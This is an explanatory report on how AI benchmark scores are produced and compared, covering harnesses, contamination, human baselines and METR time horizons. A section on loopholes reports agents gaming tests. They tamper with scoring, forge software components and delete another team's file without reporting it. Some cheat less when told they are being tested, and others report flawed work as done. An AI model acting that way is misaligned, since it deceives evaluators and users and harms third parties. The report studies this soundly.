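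In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9 percent on at least one of five attempts, and 15.5 percent on all five. If every task had been equally hard, the best-of-five score would have been 88 percent, so the model must have failed many tasks almost every time. A best-of-five score also depends on knowing which attempt succeeded. The benchmark's grader can check this, but a user with a new bug often has no such test.

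### Memory, time and access to the model

A model that runs programs during a test needs memory and processor time, and the tester decides how much it gets. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares the same Claude model's results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. The strictest setting shut down a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, even briefly. Such technical failures affected 5.8 percent of tasks under that setting and 0.5 percent with no limit, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit.

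Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra memory mainly prevented crashes, and the success rate barely changed because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, success rose by almost 4 points while technical failures fell by only 1.6. The model could now use approaches that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages. In a statistics task, some models begin by installing a standard set of Python tools, which uses up a small memory allowance before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and are unaffected, so the memory limit changes which models do well.

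SWE-bench tasks need less memory, and increasing it fivefold raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups.

Time limits seem to matter less, at least on SWE-Bench Pro V2. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task, and 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs reached the limit. The unfinished patches still passed in 65 of those runs, so more time could have added at most 13 tasks, or 2 points.

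Outside testers usually access a model through an online interface provided by its developer or another company. Epoch AI found that some providers cut answers short or returned empty ones. One ignored the tester's choice of reasoning effort, so an OpenAI model with downloadable weights scored the same at all three levels. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a simulated customer-service test, between its own interface and the common standard one. Prompt wording had less effect. When Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures on GPQA Diamond, average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent, a difference that could be due to chance because the test has only 198 questions.

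### Missing tasks and changed versions

OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because it could not get the other 23 to run reliably. A model that scored 70 percent on those 477 tasks would score between 66.8 percent on the full set, if it failed all 23 of the others, and 71.4 percent, if it solved them all.

Changes between versions can be much larger. The revisions of SWE-Bench Pro and OSWorld each affected most of the tasks. If an older model was tested on the first version of a benchmark and a newer model on the second, the difference in their scores would reflect both progress in the models and repairs to the benchmark. The safest way to compare generations is to rerun the older model on the new version, in the same harness as the newer model.

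### Developers' scores and independent reruns

Epoch AI compared eight published GPQA Diamond scores with its own runs of the same models. The models' developers had published seven of those scores. Mistral had not published one, so Epoch AI used an outside tester's result that Mistral had endorsed.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference (points) | Standard error of Epoch AI's score |
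|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences between the developers' scores and Epoch AI's is statistically significant. Six of the seven developers reported higher scores than Epoch AI did. Across all seven, the developers' scores are 1.1 points higher on average, which is only about one standard error. The comparison rules out large exaggerations but not small ones. It covers only one model per developer, all released by 2025, on a test with very few settings to adjust.

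Coding tests have many more. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research organisation, tried to reproduce developers' scores on SWE-Bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives results with OpenAI's own harness, Codex, and with Terminus-2, a simple harness that offers only a command line.

| Model | CAIS, Terminus-2 | CAIS, Codex | Developer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
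| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | Not listed | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | Not listed | 51.6% |

Using OpenAI's harness, CAIS measured a score for GPT-5.4 within 3 points of OpenAI's own figure, a gap that could easily be due to chance. CAIS had also hidden the projects' earlier and later code and blocked GitHub, so the models it tested had less opportunity to copy published fixes. The result therefore broadly supports OpenAI's figure.

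Scores are harder to compare between companies. GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the developers' own scores, but trails it by 6.2 points in Terminus-2. Using a common harness does not settle which model is better, because OpenAI's models consistently score higher in Codex, by between 4 points for GPT-5.4 and 25 for GPT-5. Someone studying the models themselves would do better to test all of them in several harnesses, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends, while someone choosing a coding tool would want to compare each model in the harness they would use.

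### Footnotes, internal benchmarks and audit trails

Developers disclose some of these problems in small print. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI marks the SWE-Bench Pro score on its GPT-5.5 launch page with an asterisk and a note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". In a footnote to its launch of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic says that its memorisation checks flagged some of the problems in three versions of SWE-bench. Readers can't work out from these notes how many points to take off. A score that leaves out the suspicious tasks, like the one Anthropic had calculated for Claude Mythos Preview, is more useful.

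Launch pages also quote benchmarks that no outsider can check. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1 percent on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5 percent for GPT-5.4. It gave no results for other companies' models and did not describe the tasks or how they were reviewed. If the two models' errors were independent, a lead of 4.6 points would be statistically significant only on a test with at least about 750 tasks, and readers of the announcement cannot tell whether Expert-SWE is that large.

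Keeping tasks secret is a reasonable defence against contamination. Scale AI does this with part of SWE-Bench Pro, but it tests many companies' models on that part and has published how it built the benchmark. With Expert-SWE, by contrast, the model's developer wrote the test, ran it and chose which results to publish.

Ganhotra sums up his proposal for fuller disclosure as "no leaderboard without an audit trail". His November 2026 article will appear in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. Publishers would have to disclose audit results, hidden requirements in the tests, what reviewers had removed and how much uncertainty remained. The same rule would apply to companies' internal benchmarks. He imagines an engineering director who reorganises a team because a sales presentation cites a 70 percent score on SWE-bench Verified, without knowing that models may have seen some of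 the tasks in training.

The proposal would have let outsiders check the audits behind both of OpenAI's retractions. However, publishing the hidden requirements would also let developers train their models on them. Most of the proposal's items describe the benchmark rather than the particular run. Zhang and colleagues cover the run by asking testers to disclose the harness and either use the same one for all models or vary it systematically. Dan and colleagues come close to this standard. They list each result under its model, reasoning effort and harness, and they released the records of all 5,778 runs in their harness study.

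### Loopholes favour models that use them

If a test has a loophole, models that use it score higher. Suppose model A solves 70 percent of the tasks and never cheats, while model B solves 60 percent and gets past the grader on 40 percent of the rest by cheating. B scores 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 76 percent and ranks above A. B overtakes A once it cheats successfully on more than a quarter of the tasks it can't solve. In Cursor's test on SWE-Bench Pro, the weaker of two models gained more from access to the published fixes.

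Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. The rates ranged from 0.8 percent of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 4 Neon, from the same developer as Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 8.0 percent of runs.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of whether AI agents cheat, with 25 scenarios in 11 simulated work environments. Each model attempts every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report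 the deletion.

Readers can't simply subtract these rates from benchmark scores, because the effect of cheating depends on the loopholes in each benchmark. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, where models had no internet access, Dan and colleagues caught Gemini forging software components or their records in three of 642 tasks. Claude Opus 5 and Inkling also forged a component. The forgeries worked on the agent's own machine but failed when the grader applied the patch to a clean copy. Without that check, cheating would have added about half a point to Gemini's score.

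The effect was much larger in a cybersecurity test with weaker controls. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an average pass rate of 41.5 percent for 22 models, but 26.1 percent without the passes that involved cheating. Some models' scores were up to five times as high with those passes as without them. The lower average may understate the models' ability, because a model that looks up an answer might have found it unaided, as Claude Opus 4.8 did on most of the SWE-Bench Pro fixes it had copied.

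Cheating rates also depend on the set-up. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task designed to tempt models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Claude Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The results come from a single task, and the post calls them very tentative. But if some models cheat less when they recognise that they are being tested, a low measured rate may not carry over to everyday use. Detection is also imperfect. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that its counts show what its review tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

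### Joining benchmarks into one scale

Models from different generations often have no informative test in common, because old benchmarks are too easy for new models and new benchmarks are too hard for old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by linking benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them. It combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

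The method applies the formula from item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. With C for the model's capability and D for the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score P is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The slope a shows how sharply scores rise as capability increases. Solving for the distance between capability and difficulty gives

C − D = ln(P / (1 − P)) / a

Suppose an old model scores 80 percent on an easy benchmark and 20 percent on a hard one, and both have a slope of 0.1. The old model is then 13.9 points above the easy benchmark and 13.9 points below the hard one. A new model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 70 percent, which puts it 8.5 points above that benchmark. It is therefore 22.3 points more capable than the old model, and its expected score on the easy benchmark is about 97 percent.

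In practice, the slopes are also unknown, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores together. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent to be included, because a score near 0 or 100 percent is weak evidence of the model's place on the scale.

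On this scale, raising a score from 90 to 95 percent represents 3.7 times as large a gain in capability as raising it from 50 to 55 percent, whatever the slope. The gain is proportional to the increase in the logarithm of P / (1 − P), the number of successes per failure. Between 50 and 55 percent, this ratio rises from 1 to 1.22 and its logarithm increases by 0.20. Between 90 and 95 percent, the ratio rises from 9 to 19 and its logarithm increases by 0.75. On ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark with a slope of 0.21, the lower gain is about 1.0 index points and the higher one about 3.6. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, they are 2.5 and 9.3.

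A few points near the top can therefore represent substantial progress, even though a test measures ability less precisely near its ceiling.

### What the scale assumes

The formula assumes that a perfect model would score 100 percent. If GPQA Diamond's true ceiling is about 96.5 percent, a rise from 90 to 95 percent represents about twice the gain that the formula shows, because a model at 95 percent already answers nearly all the sound questions correctly. If all the leading models score just below an unrecognised ceiling, the formula understates how fast they are improving.

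Contamination usually has the opposite effect. If leaked answers raise a model's score from 90 to 95 percent, its estimated capability rises by as much as it would for a genuine improvement from 50 to 68 percent. Other benchmarks in the index dilute the error, unless they have leaked too. If most new models have seen the same benchmark, part of the leak's effect may appear as a lower difficulty estimate or a steeper slope for that benchmark, which also shifts the capability estimates for models that never saw it.

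The method also reduces each model to a single capability score. This works fairly well overall, as the formula explained 81 percent of the variation in Ho and colleagues' data for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, a test with images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. An index with more coding tests would therefore favour Anthropic's Claude models.

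The assumption may hold less well for newer models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* looked for a single common factor behind scores on four benchmarks. That factor explained 92 percent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. It explained only 64 percent among models released after reasoning models appeared in September 2024, but there were just four of these, too few to establish a trend.

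Differences in how the underlying scores were produced also affect a linked scale. Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions, but took other scores from outside sources that often used different harnesses for different models. The calculation also uses average scores instead of answers to individual questions, so splitting one benchmark in half would double its weight.

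Values of the same index are not always comparable either. Anthropic has an internal version that covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, according to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the research group. Few scores connect the private benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's values are not directly comparable with those Epoch AI publishes.

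## What would make a comparison between models and people sound?

In a sound comparison, people and models do the same tasks under similar conditions, the people tested belong to the group the claim is about, and there are enough tasks to tell a real difference from luck. Few published human baselines include enough detail for readers to check any of this. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduced tests in which models answer questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human score, and another 28 gave one without the number of people tested. Only one stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. The studies may have been careful, as Kang and colleagues point out, but readers can't tell from the papers.

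### The choices behind a human score

Which people to test depends on what the comparison is meant to show. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI with human abilities in general, recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. That sample would be wrong for GPQA, because most adults could only guess at the answers.

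Recruitment and pay affect how hard people try. *MANBench* (2025), a test for models that handle images and text, recruited 575 people, mainly through social media, and paid them $2 for about 20 minutes, or about $6 an hour. GPQA's experts earned almost $100 an hour. Suppose that attentive people score 75 percent on a test with four options per question, but one participant in ten clicks at random. The average falls to 70 percent, a five-point drop that is almost twice GPT-5.4's lead over the students on OSWorld. Researchers therefore often include attention checks, questions that anyone who reads them will get right.

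A sound comparison must also account for time and tools. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 424 online workers earned £15 an hour and spent about three minutes on each item. They could use the internet and AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. Their score is a reasonable baseline for how people work today, but not for what people can do unaided. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and AI systems the same instructions, answer format and tools.

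Kang and colleagues measured how much such conditions affect people's accuracy. They took 960 questions from ten image benchmarks and reduced each to two answer options. Participants saw the image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before or after it. Average accuracy ranged from 66.9 percent with the brief view to 81.0 percent when participants read the question first and had unlimited time. Of the 20 models tested on the same questions, 13 beat the people who had the brief view, and six beat those who had the best conditions.

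Three of the ten benchmarks already had a published human score. The comparison in the table is approximate because the published scores cover all of a benchmark's questions in their original format, whereas Kang and colleagues used 96 questions from each.

| Benchmark | Published human score | Glimpse, question afterwards | Unlimited time, question first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground (matching images and captions) | 89.5% | 66.5% | 87.5% |
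| MMVP (paired visual questions) | 95.7% | 65.1% | 82.5% |
| V* (small details in large images) | 98.95% | 48.0% | 60.6% |

The gap on V* probably comes from the display. Participants saw each image at a fixed size and could not zoom in, so some details may have been too small to see. The stronger models' advantage over people was concentrated in the same kind of question. V* and two other benchmarks supplied only 30 percent of all questions, but 76 percent of those that these models got right and most people under the best conditions got wrong. A developer could report these results as superhuman vision, although a larger screen might have removed much of the difference.

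The answer format has to match too. When Kang and colleagues restored the original two to five options on 192 of the questions, human scores fell by 16 to 21 points, so a human score from an easy format can't serve as a baseline for a model tested in a harder one. The tasks also have to match, but OpenAI compared GPT-5.4's result on the revised OSWorld with the students' 72.4 percent on the original.

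*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, covers many of these choices. It draws on several earlier proposals, including recommendations for human baselines by Wei and colleagues. Developers who follow it state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and what time and resources they had. They must include this information in their own report on the model, even if the benchmark's creators have already published it.

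### Average, best individual or team

The same answers can produce very different human scores depending on how they are combined. If five people each have a 75 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 90 percent of the time. People tend to get the same questions wrong, so the gain is usually smaller. If errors are independent, at least one of the five is right 99.9 percent of the time, but that figure is useful only if the group can recognise who is right.

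The best individual's score is also misleading, because it depends on luck and on the number of people tested. Suppose 20 people, each with a true success rate of 75 percent, take a test of 100 tasks. The top scorer will typically get about 83 percent. With more participants, the top score would rise even if no one were more able. Burnell and colleagues mention the best score in their sample as a possible standard, but note that its uncertainty is hard to calculate.

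They prefer to report the percentage of people whom an AI system outperforms, which an average alone doesn't show. For example, a model that scores 80 percent is five points above a human average of 75 percent. If people's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, the model beats about 95 percent of them. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it beats only 69 percent.

### How many tasks and people a comparison needs

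Suppose a model's true success rate is 3 points higher than people's, and both are near 75 percent. The measured gap is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured gap would fall below that threshold half the time by chance. For a study to detect the gap 80 percent of the time, which is the usual target, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total.

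If the model and the people do separate sets of n tasks, the standard error of the difference is √(2p(1 − p) / n), where p is the success rate. Setting the gap d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 2.8² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

With p = 0.75 and d = 0.03, this is 7.84 × 0.375 / 0.0009, or about 3,300 tasks per side. By the same formula, OSWorld's 361 tasks are enough to detect a gap of about 9 points.

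A paired comparison, in which the model and the people do the same tasks, needs fewer of them. Each task adds +1 to the difference if only the model succeeds, −1 if only the person does, and 0 if they have the same result. If the two disagree on a share q of the tasks, the variance of these values is q − d², and the number of tasks needed is

n = 2.8² × (q − d²) / d²

If successes by people and models were unrelated, their results would differ on 37.5 percent of the tasks, and the comparison would again need about 3,300 tasks. If their results differed on only 15 percent, about 1,300 shared tasks would be enough. This calculation can't be done from a published average alone. Kang and colleagues plan to release every participant's answer to every question so others can make paired comparisons with new models.

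A large number of tasks does not make up for a small number of people. Suppose 33 people do 100 tasks each, and their true success rates have a standard deviation of 6 points. The choice of people then gives the human average a standard error of 1.0 point, more than the 0.75 points that come from having only 3,300 results. If 330 people did ten tasks each, the number of results would be the same, but the error from the choice of people would drop to 0.3 points.

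### Blind judging by specialists: GDPval

Much professional work has no single correct answer that a program could check. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had specialists compare a model's work with a person's without telling them which was which. The tasks come from 44 occupations, including law and nursing, and take an expert about seven hours on average. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience each supplied a request based on their own work, along with the finished product, such as a report, spreadsheet or set of slides.

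GDPval has 1,320 tasks, of which the published comparisons use 220. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders from the relevant occupation judged each attempt. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original study, where graders rated its work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6 percent of comparisons. The study came from OpenAI, so a win for a competitor's model makes the result more credible. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting 83.0 percent for GPT-5.4, and it later reported 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5 and 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

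These percentages count ties in the model's favour, so a model that is only as good as the professionals will score above 50 percent if there are any ties. If a fifth of comparisons were ties, for example, it would win 40 percent and score 60 percent. GPT-5.4's result is well above any plausible score for an equally good model. Graders preferred the human's work in 17 percent of comparisons, so the model would be level with the professionals only if 66 percent of comparisons had been ties.

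Keeping the judging blind was difficult. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. A grader who recognised these habits could favour or penalise the model. Graders agreed only 71 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Averaging many comparisons reduces random disagreement, but it does not remove preferences that most graders share, such as a preference for attractive slides. Claude Opus 4.1 was strongest in layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly.

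The win rate also doesn't distinguish minor losses from serious ones. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing work, they most often called it acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29 percent of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3 percent that were "catastrophic", a category for harmful errors such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23 percent, they thought the model's work was better. A client might accept a slightly dull presentation from a cheap model, but not an occasional dangerous mistake.

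A win rate also does not translate directly into time saved. GPT-5 finished its work about 90 times as fast as the experts, who needed 404 minutes on average. But an expert took 109 minutes to judge a piece of work, and GPT-5's was better than the human's only 39 percent of the time. If an expert checks all of the model's work and redoes the 61 percent that is not better, the average time per task is about 360 minutes, a saving of 11 percent.

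GDPval leaves out physical work, jobs that depend on conversations with colleagues, and tasks that require proprietary software. It also gives the model full instructions, but working out what a client wants is often part of the job. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 percent of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The professionals had an advantage because they had set the tasks and knew the background.

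### Questions without answers yet: forecasting

Forecasting avoids both leaked answers and disputes over taste. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a regular contest in which professional forecasters and AI bots estimate the probabilities of events in the coming months. No model can have memorised the answers or look them up, because the events have not happened yet. One question in the spring 2026 contest was whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March.

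For the main comparison, Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one and those of the ten best bots into another. It picks the bots by their results on separate questions, so that luck on the shared ones does not decide who represents the machines. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. The bots' score is

100 × ln(P_bots / P_pros)

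where P is the probability that each team gave to the outcome that occurred. If the bots gave it 80 percent and the professionals 85 percent, the bots score −6.1.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots averaged −0.26 points per question against the professionals in the summer 2026 contest. They had scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. The summer result is a statistical tie (p = 0.935), since two equally good teams would produce a gap at least this large 93.5 percent of the time. This does not prove that the teams are equal, because the p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, and the true difference could plausibly be anything from 6 points in the bots' favour to 6.5 in the professionals'.

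The result also depends on who competes. On a leaderboard of individuals, the professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the team of the best ten. So the contest supports the claim that a selected team of bots forecasts about as well as a team of professionals, but not the claim that the best bot matches the best person.

A second comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, supports the same conclusion. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional forecasting record. Good Judgment, a company that sells their predictions, disputes such conclusions in *Not So Fast*. It objects that Metaculus's questions are all short-term and that language models have not equalled superforecasters in its own work for clients, though it admits that this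 sample is small. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its first point is sound, because a contest that ends within months cannot test forecasts of events ten years away.

The Metaculus contest also sets different conditions for professionals and bots. In spring 2026, the professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Each professional's score therefore partly reflects the work of the group. Forecasting tests only judgement about questions that somebody else has written, so it cannot replace a test of producing a report or repairing a program.

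### Are people or models at a disadvantage?

A common objection to human baselines is that the participants had little reason to try hard or did not know the tools. The students who took OSWorld, for example, did not know the tools. Researchers can reduce these problems by paying for correct answers, allowing time to practise, or recruiting people who use the software every day.

Careful recruitment can also make the baseline unusually strong. GDPval accepted fewer than 10 percent of the professionals who applied and required a record of recognition and promotion. A model that loses to them might still do better than a typical worker in the same occupation.

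The opposite objection is that models get less help than a new employee would. They usually have one attempt and no feedback from a supervisor, as in METR's study. Maintainers in that study accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, even though they had all passed a review before.

An experiment with GDPval shows that even simple feedback can help. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues gave the model general instructions to avoid certain characters, convert its documents to images and inspect them before submitting them. The squares disappeared, and the model's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. A manager who saw the first file would probably have asked for the same changes.

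One study could test both objections. People and models could do one set of tasks without preparation, then receive the same practice material and feedback and do a second set of equal difficulty. If the people improved more, the first comparison had understated what people could do once they knew the tools, and if the models improved more, it had understated what models could do with ordinary supervision.

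## How are progress and risk judged once a test is saturated?

Evaluators usually replace a saturated test with a harder one, but harder tests have become difficult to build. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes a test that was saturated before its release. The test has 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Models see only screenshots and act only through clicks and keystrokes, and a program checks the files they save. Three models scored 98 percent. The testers tried several ways of making the tasks harder, such as changing them until a model failed, but none produced fair tasks that separated the leading models. Most of the lost points came from two tasks that involve following a drawn line. On the other 50, the top four models scored between 99.5 and 100 percent.

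The scores don't show how often models reported flawed work as done. Of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, models reported 349 as done without mentioning any limitation. A user who relied on such reports would miss most of the errors.

### Longer tasks: OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the tasks in the original OSWorld. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by reading the company's guidelines, finding the amounts in receipts, emails and bank records, and recovering the employee's details from an earlier report. A new email changes the claim partway through. Where the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user, who is simulated by another AI model.

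The new version corrects several faults of the old one. Its 31 websites run on the testers' own servers, so a redesign at TripAdvisor can no longer break a task. Two people solved every task to check it, and the researchers searched for ways to earn credit dishonestly. For example, a grader that checks only the waypoints of a walking route would also accept a driving route. Some tasks now check for side effects, which the original grader ignored. In one, an agent published a software project without noticing that it contained a secret access key.

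Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints. An agent completes a task only if it passes all of them, but the partial score gives credit for those it passes. The table shows the results at release for four models.

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |
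| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 |

Claude Opus 4.8 earned an average of 43 percent of the points on the tasks it did not complete. Most failures came from dropping a stated constraint, missing information that arrived during the task, guessing instead of asking the user, or skipping a final check. The agents rarely had trouble using the mouse or writing code.

An agent's task completion rate can rise much faster than its pass rate on individual checkpoints. If an agent had a 95 percent chance of passing each of a task's 27 checkpoints, and its errors were independent, it would complete 25 percent of tasks (0.95²⁷). With a 97.5 percent chance, it would complete about 50 percent. Real errors tend to cluster, since overlooking one email can make an agent fail several checkpoints, but a low completion rate can still rise sharply within one or two model generations.

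The models did much worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 percent of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10 percent of the tasks that take between 137 and 163 minutes, and none completed any that take longer. These percentages are rough because each group contains only a fraction of the 108 tasks.

Newer models score far higher, but the published figures are easy to misread. OpenAI reported 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) gives 73 percent for Sai, an agent from Simular, and 62.57 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It treats the 73 percent as the share of tasks that need no human help. These figures are more likely to be partial scores, because GPT-5.6 Sol would then have gained 13 points over its predecessor, GPT-5.5, which had a partial score of 49.5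 percent. If the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol were for completed tasks, the gain would be almost 50 points.

If GPT-6 Astra's 72.6 percent includes partial credit, the share of workflows it completes depends on its average score on the ones it doesn't complete. It would complete about half of all workflows if that average were 43 percent, as it was for Claude Opus 4.8, and only about a third if it were 60 percent. Epoch AI avoids this confusion by charting completed tasks and keeping partial scores in a separate data file.

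Differences in set-up can also make results incomparable. In the original tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user and judged the parts of the work that a program could not check, which account for 11.5 percent of the points. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used one model, Qwen 3.7-Plus, as the agent, the user and the judge, and gave it direct access to a command line. A model that judges its own work may overlook the same mistakes it overlooked while doing the work.

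OSWorld 2.0 also has only 108 tasks. If two models each complete about half of them, one must lead by more than 13 points for the difference to be statistically significant, unless the testers compare the models task by task. One run of Claude Opus 4.8 over all the tasks cost about $7,800, so few testers will average ten runs. The tasks are also public, which exposes them to contamination. People solved each task to check that it was solvable, so their success can't serve as a human baseline.

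### METR's time horizons

METR uses the length of tasks as the scale itself. To find a model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their successful times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that relates success to length, which can be written as

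P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. METR also reports the task length at which P is 80 percent. If b is 1, that length is a quarter of h, so a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed on 80 percent of three-hour tasks.

The scale has no maximum score and can be extended by adding longer tasks. Its unit also means more to most people than a percentage does, though they often misunderstand it. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. The human times come from professionals new to the project, who need longer than someone who knows the code. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't necessarily have an even chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon is about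 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Testers can locate the point where a model fails half the time only if they have many tasks that it fails. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR expanded its collection to 228 tasks. Only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. The following month, METR (2026) described the expanded collection as nearly saturated.

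The estimates became much less precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. The top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom. At METR's estimated rate of progress since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, models would need almost 16 months to go from the bottom to the top. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

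Longer tasks take a lot of work to create. According to a commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, measuring how long people took on the original tasks required several researcher-years, and the resulting set of times is incomplete. The commenter also expects longer tasks to be less valid, because most work that takes a person more than 16 hours depends on colleagues, customers or other things that a self-contained test leaves out.

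The trend in METR's time horizons is more dependable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results, allowing for errors in the times recorded for humans. A plausible systematic error could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, all the horizons are too, and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would distort the trend more. For example, if METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, the long tasks would appear shorter than they are.

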